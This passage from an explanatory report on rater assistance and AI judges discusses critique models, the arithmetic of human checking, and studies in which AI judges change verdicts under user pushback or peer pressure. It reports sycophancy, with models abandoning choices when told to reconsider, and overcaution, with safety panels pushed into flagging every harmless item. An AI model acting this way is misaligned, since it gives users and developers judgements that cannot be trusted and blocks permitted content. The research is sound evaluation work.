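A developer can give raters who lack knowledge an AI assistant that points out possible errors, instead of replacing them. OpenAI has tested this. Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that model-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that models found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also invented some. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

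Those benefits are real on tasks where a person can check a criticism once someone points it out. But experiments described earlier suggest a risk of over-reliance. Participants left many wrong suggestions about emissions figures uncorrected, and people who could use a language model throughout a task were somewhat worse at judging what to trust.

Whether human checking improves on the AI's labels depends on how accurate the AI already is. Suppose raters object to 44 per cent of wrong suggested labels and 10 per cent of right ones, like the experts in *EduPanel*. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, they would correct about 13 labels in every 100 and spoil seven, raising accuracy to 76 per cent. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, they would correct about four and spoil nine, lowering accuracy to 85 per cent. At these objection rates, checking improves accuracy only if the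 AI is right less than about 81 per cent of the time.

The form of the help probably matters as well. An assistant that tells the rater "Response B is better" is suggesting a label, which puts pressure on the rater to agree. It could instead say "Response A says ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin; check this in a drug reference." A rater who checks the claim no longer depends on the assistant. A developer can test either kind of help with the pressure audit, by giving some raters no help and others help that is sometimes wrong.

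### AI judges under pressure

Developers can also have an AI model choose between the responses instead of people. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model chose a response and explained its choice, and Wu then replied in one of two ways.

In one version, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model, much as the human participants had been shown the wrong response as their own. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 per cent. The models could still see their earlier explanations. When Wu had them initially give a choice without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Six models still nearly always noticed the switch.

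In the other version, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of compliance was 91.4 per cent across thirteen models, excluding two more models for which a coding error had combined the two versions. Models that firmly corrected a false statement about their choice mostly gave up that choice when someone disagreed with it.

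The judges were not always wrong to give way, because Wu pushed for whichever response the model had rejected, which people had sometimes preferred. Many of the pairs were also close. The result shows that these judges' choices were easy to change, not that 91.4 per cent of them became wrong. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are now old.

Hu and Qu could count errors in their study of safety panels because the items had known labels. Six open models judged whether items from six datasets were safe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four models voted to. When the models worked alone, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6 per cent of harmless items, compared with 36.4 per cent for the average member. With silent peers, the panel wrongly flagged 43 per cent. When every member saw the same message, in which six simulated peers called the item unsafe, the panel flagged every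 harmless item in all six datasets, including a question about the best way to gut a fish.

The panel did worse than its average member, which flagged 87.5 per cent, for the same reason that a majority vote of tone-following raters does worse than a single such rater. Flagging takes four of the six votes, so if four models flag nearly everything, the panel does too, however the other two vote.

The models were much easier to push towards caution than towards leniency. They followed 75.3 per cent of suggestions to flag an item but only 16.8 per cent of suggestions to pass one. As a result, the share of harmful items that the panel missed hardly changed, from 6.3 per cent with silent peers to 7.7 per cent with wrong ones, and a developer who measured only missed harms would not have noticed the problem.

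Newer models were not reliably better. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 8 to 20 per cent of harmless items, depending on the dataset, while the more recent GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 12 to 58 per cent. Telling one of the open models to think independently restored only 44 per cent of the verdicts it had changed.

Pressure is nevertheless easier to remove from AI judges than from people. Hu and Qu suggest giving each reviewer a separate context, so that none sees a shared message. The developer can easily do that for every judgement, and an AI judge doesn't have to please a reviewer or worry about losing a job. A separate context would not correct a judge that is wrong about warfarin, and several copies of the same model would probably all make the same mistake. To detect such errors, the developer needs balanced gold items and a pharmacist, as with human raters.
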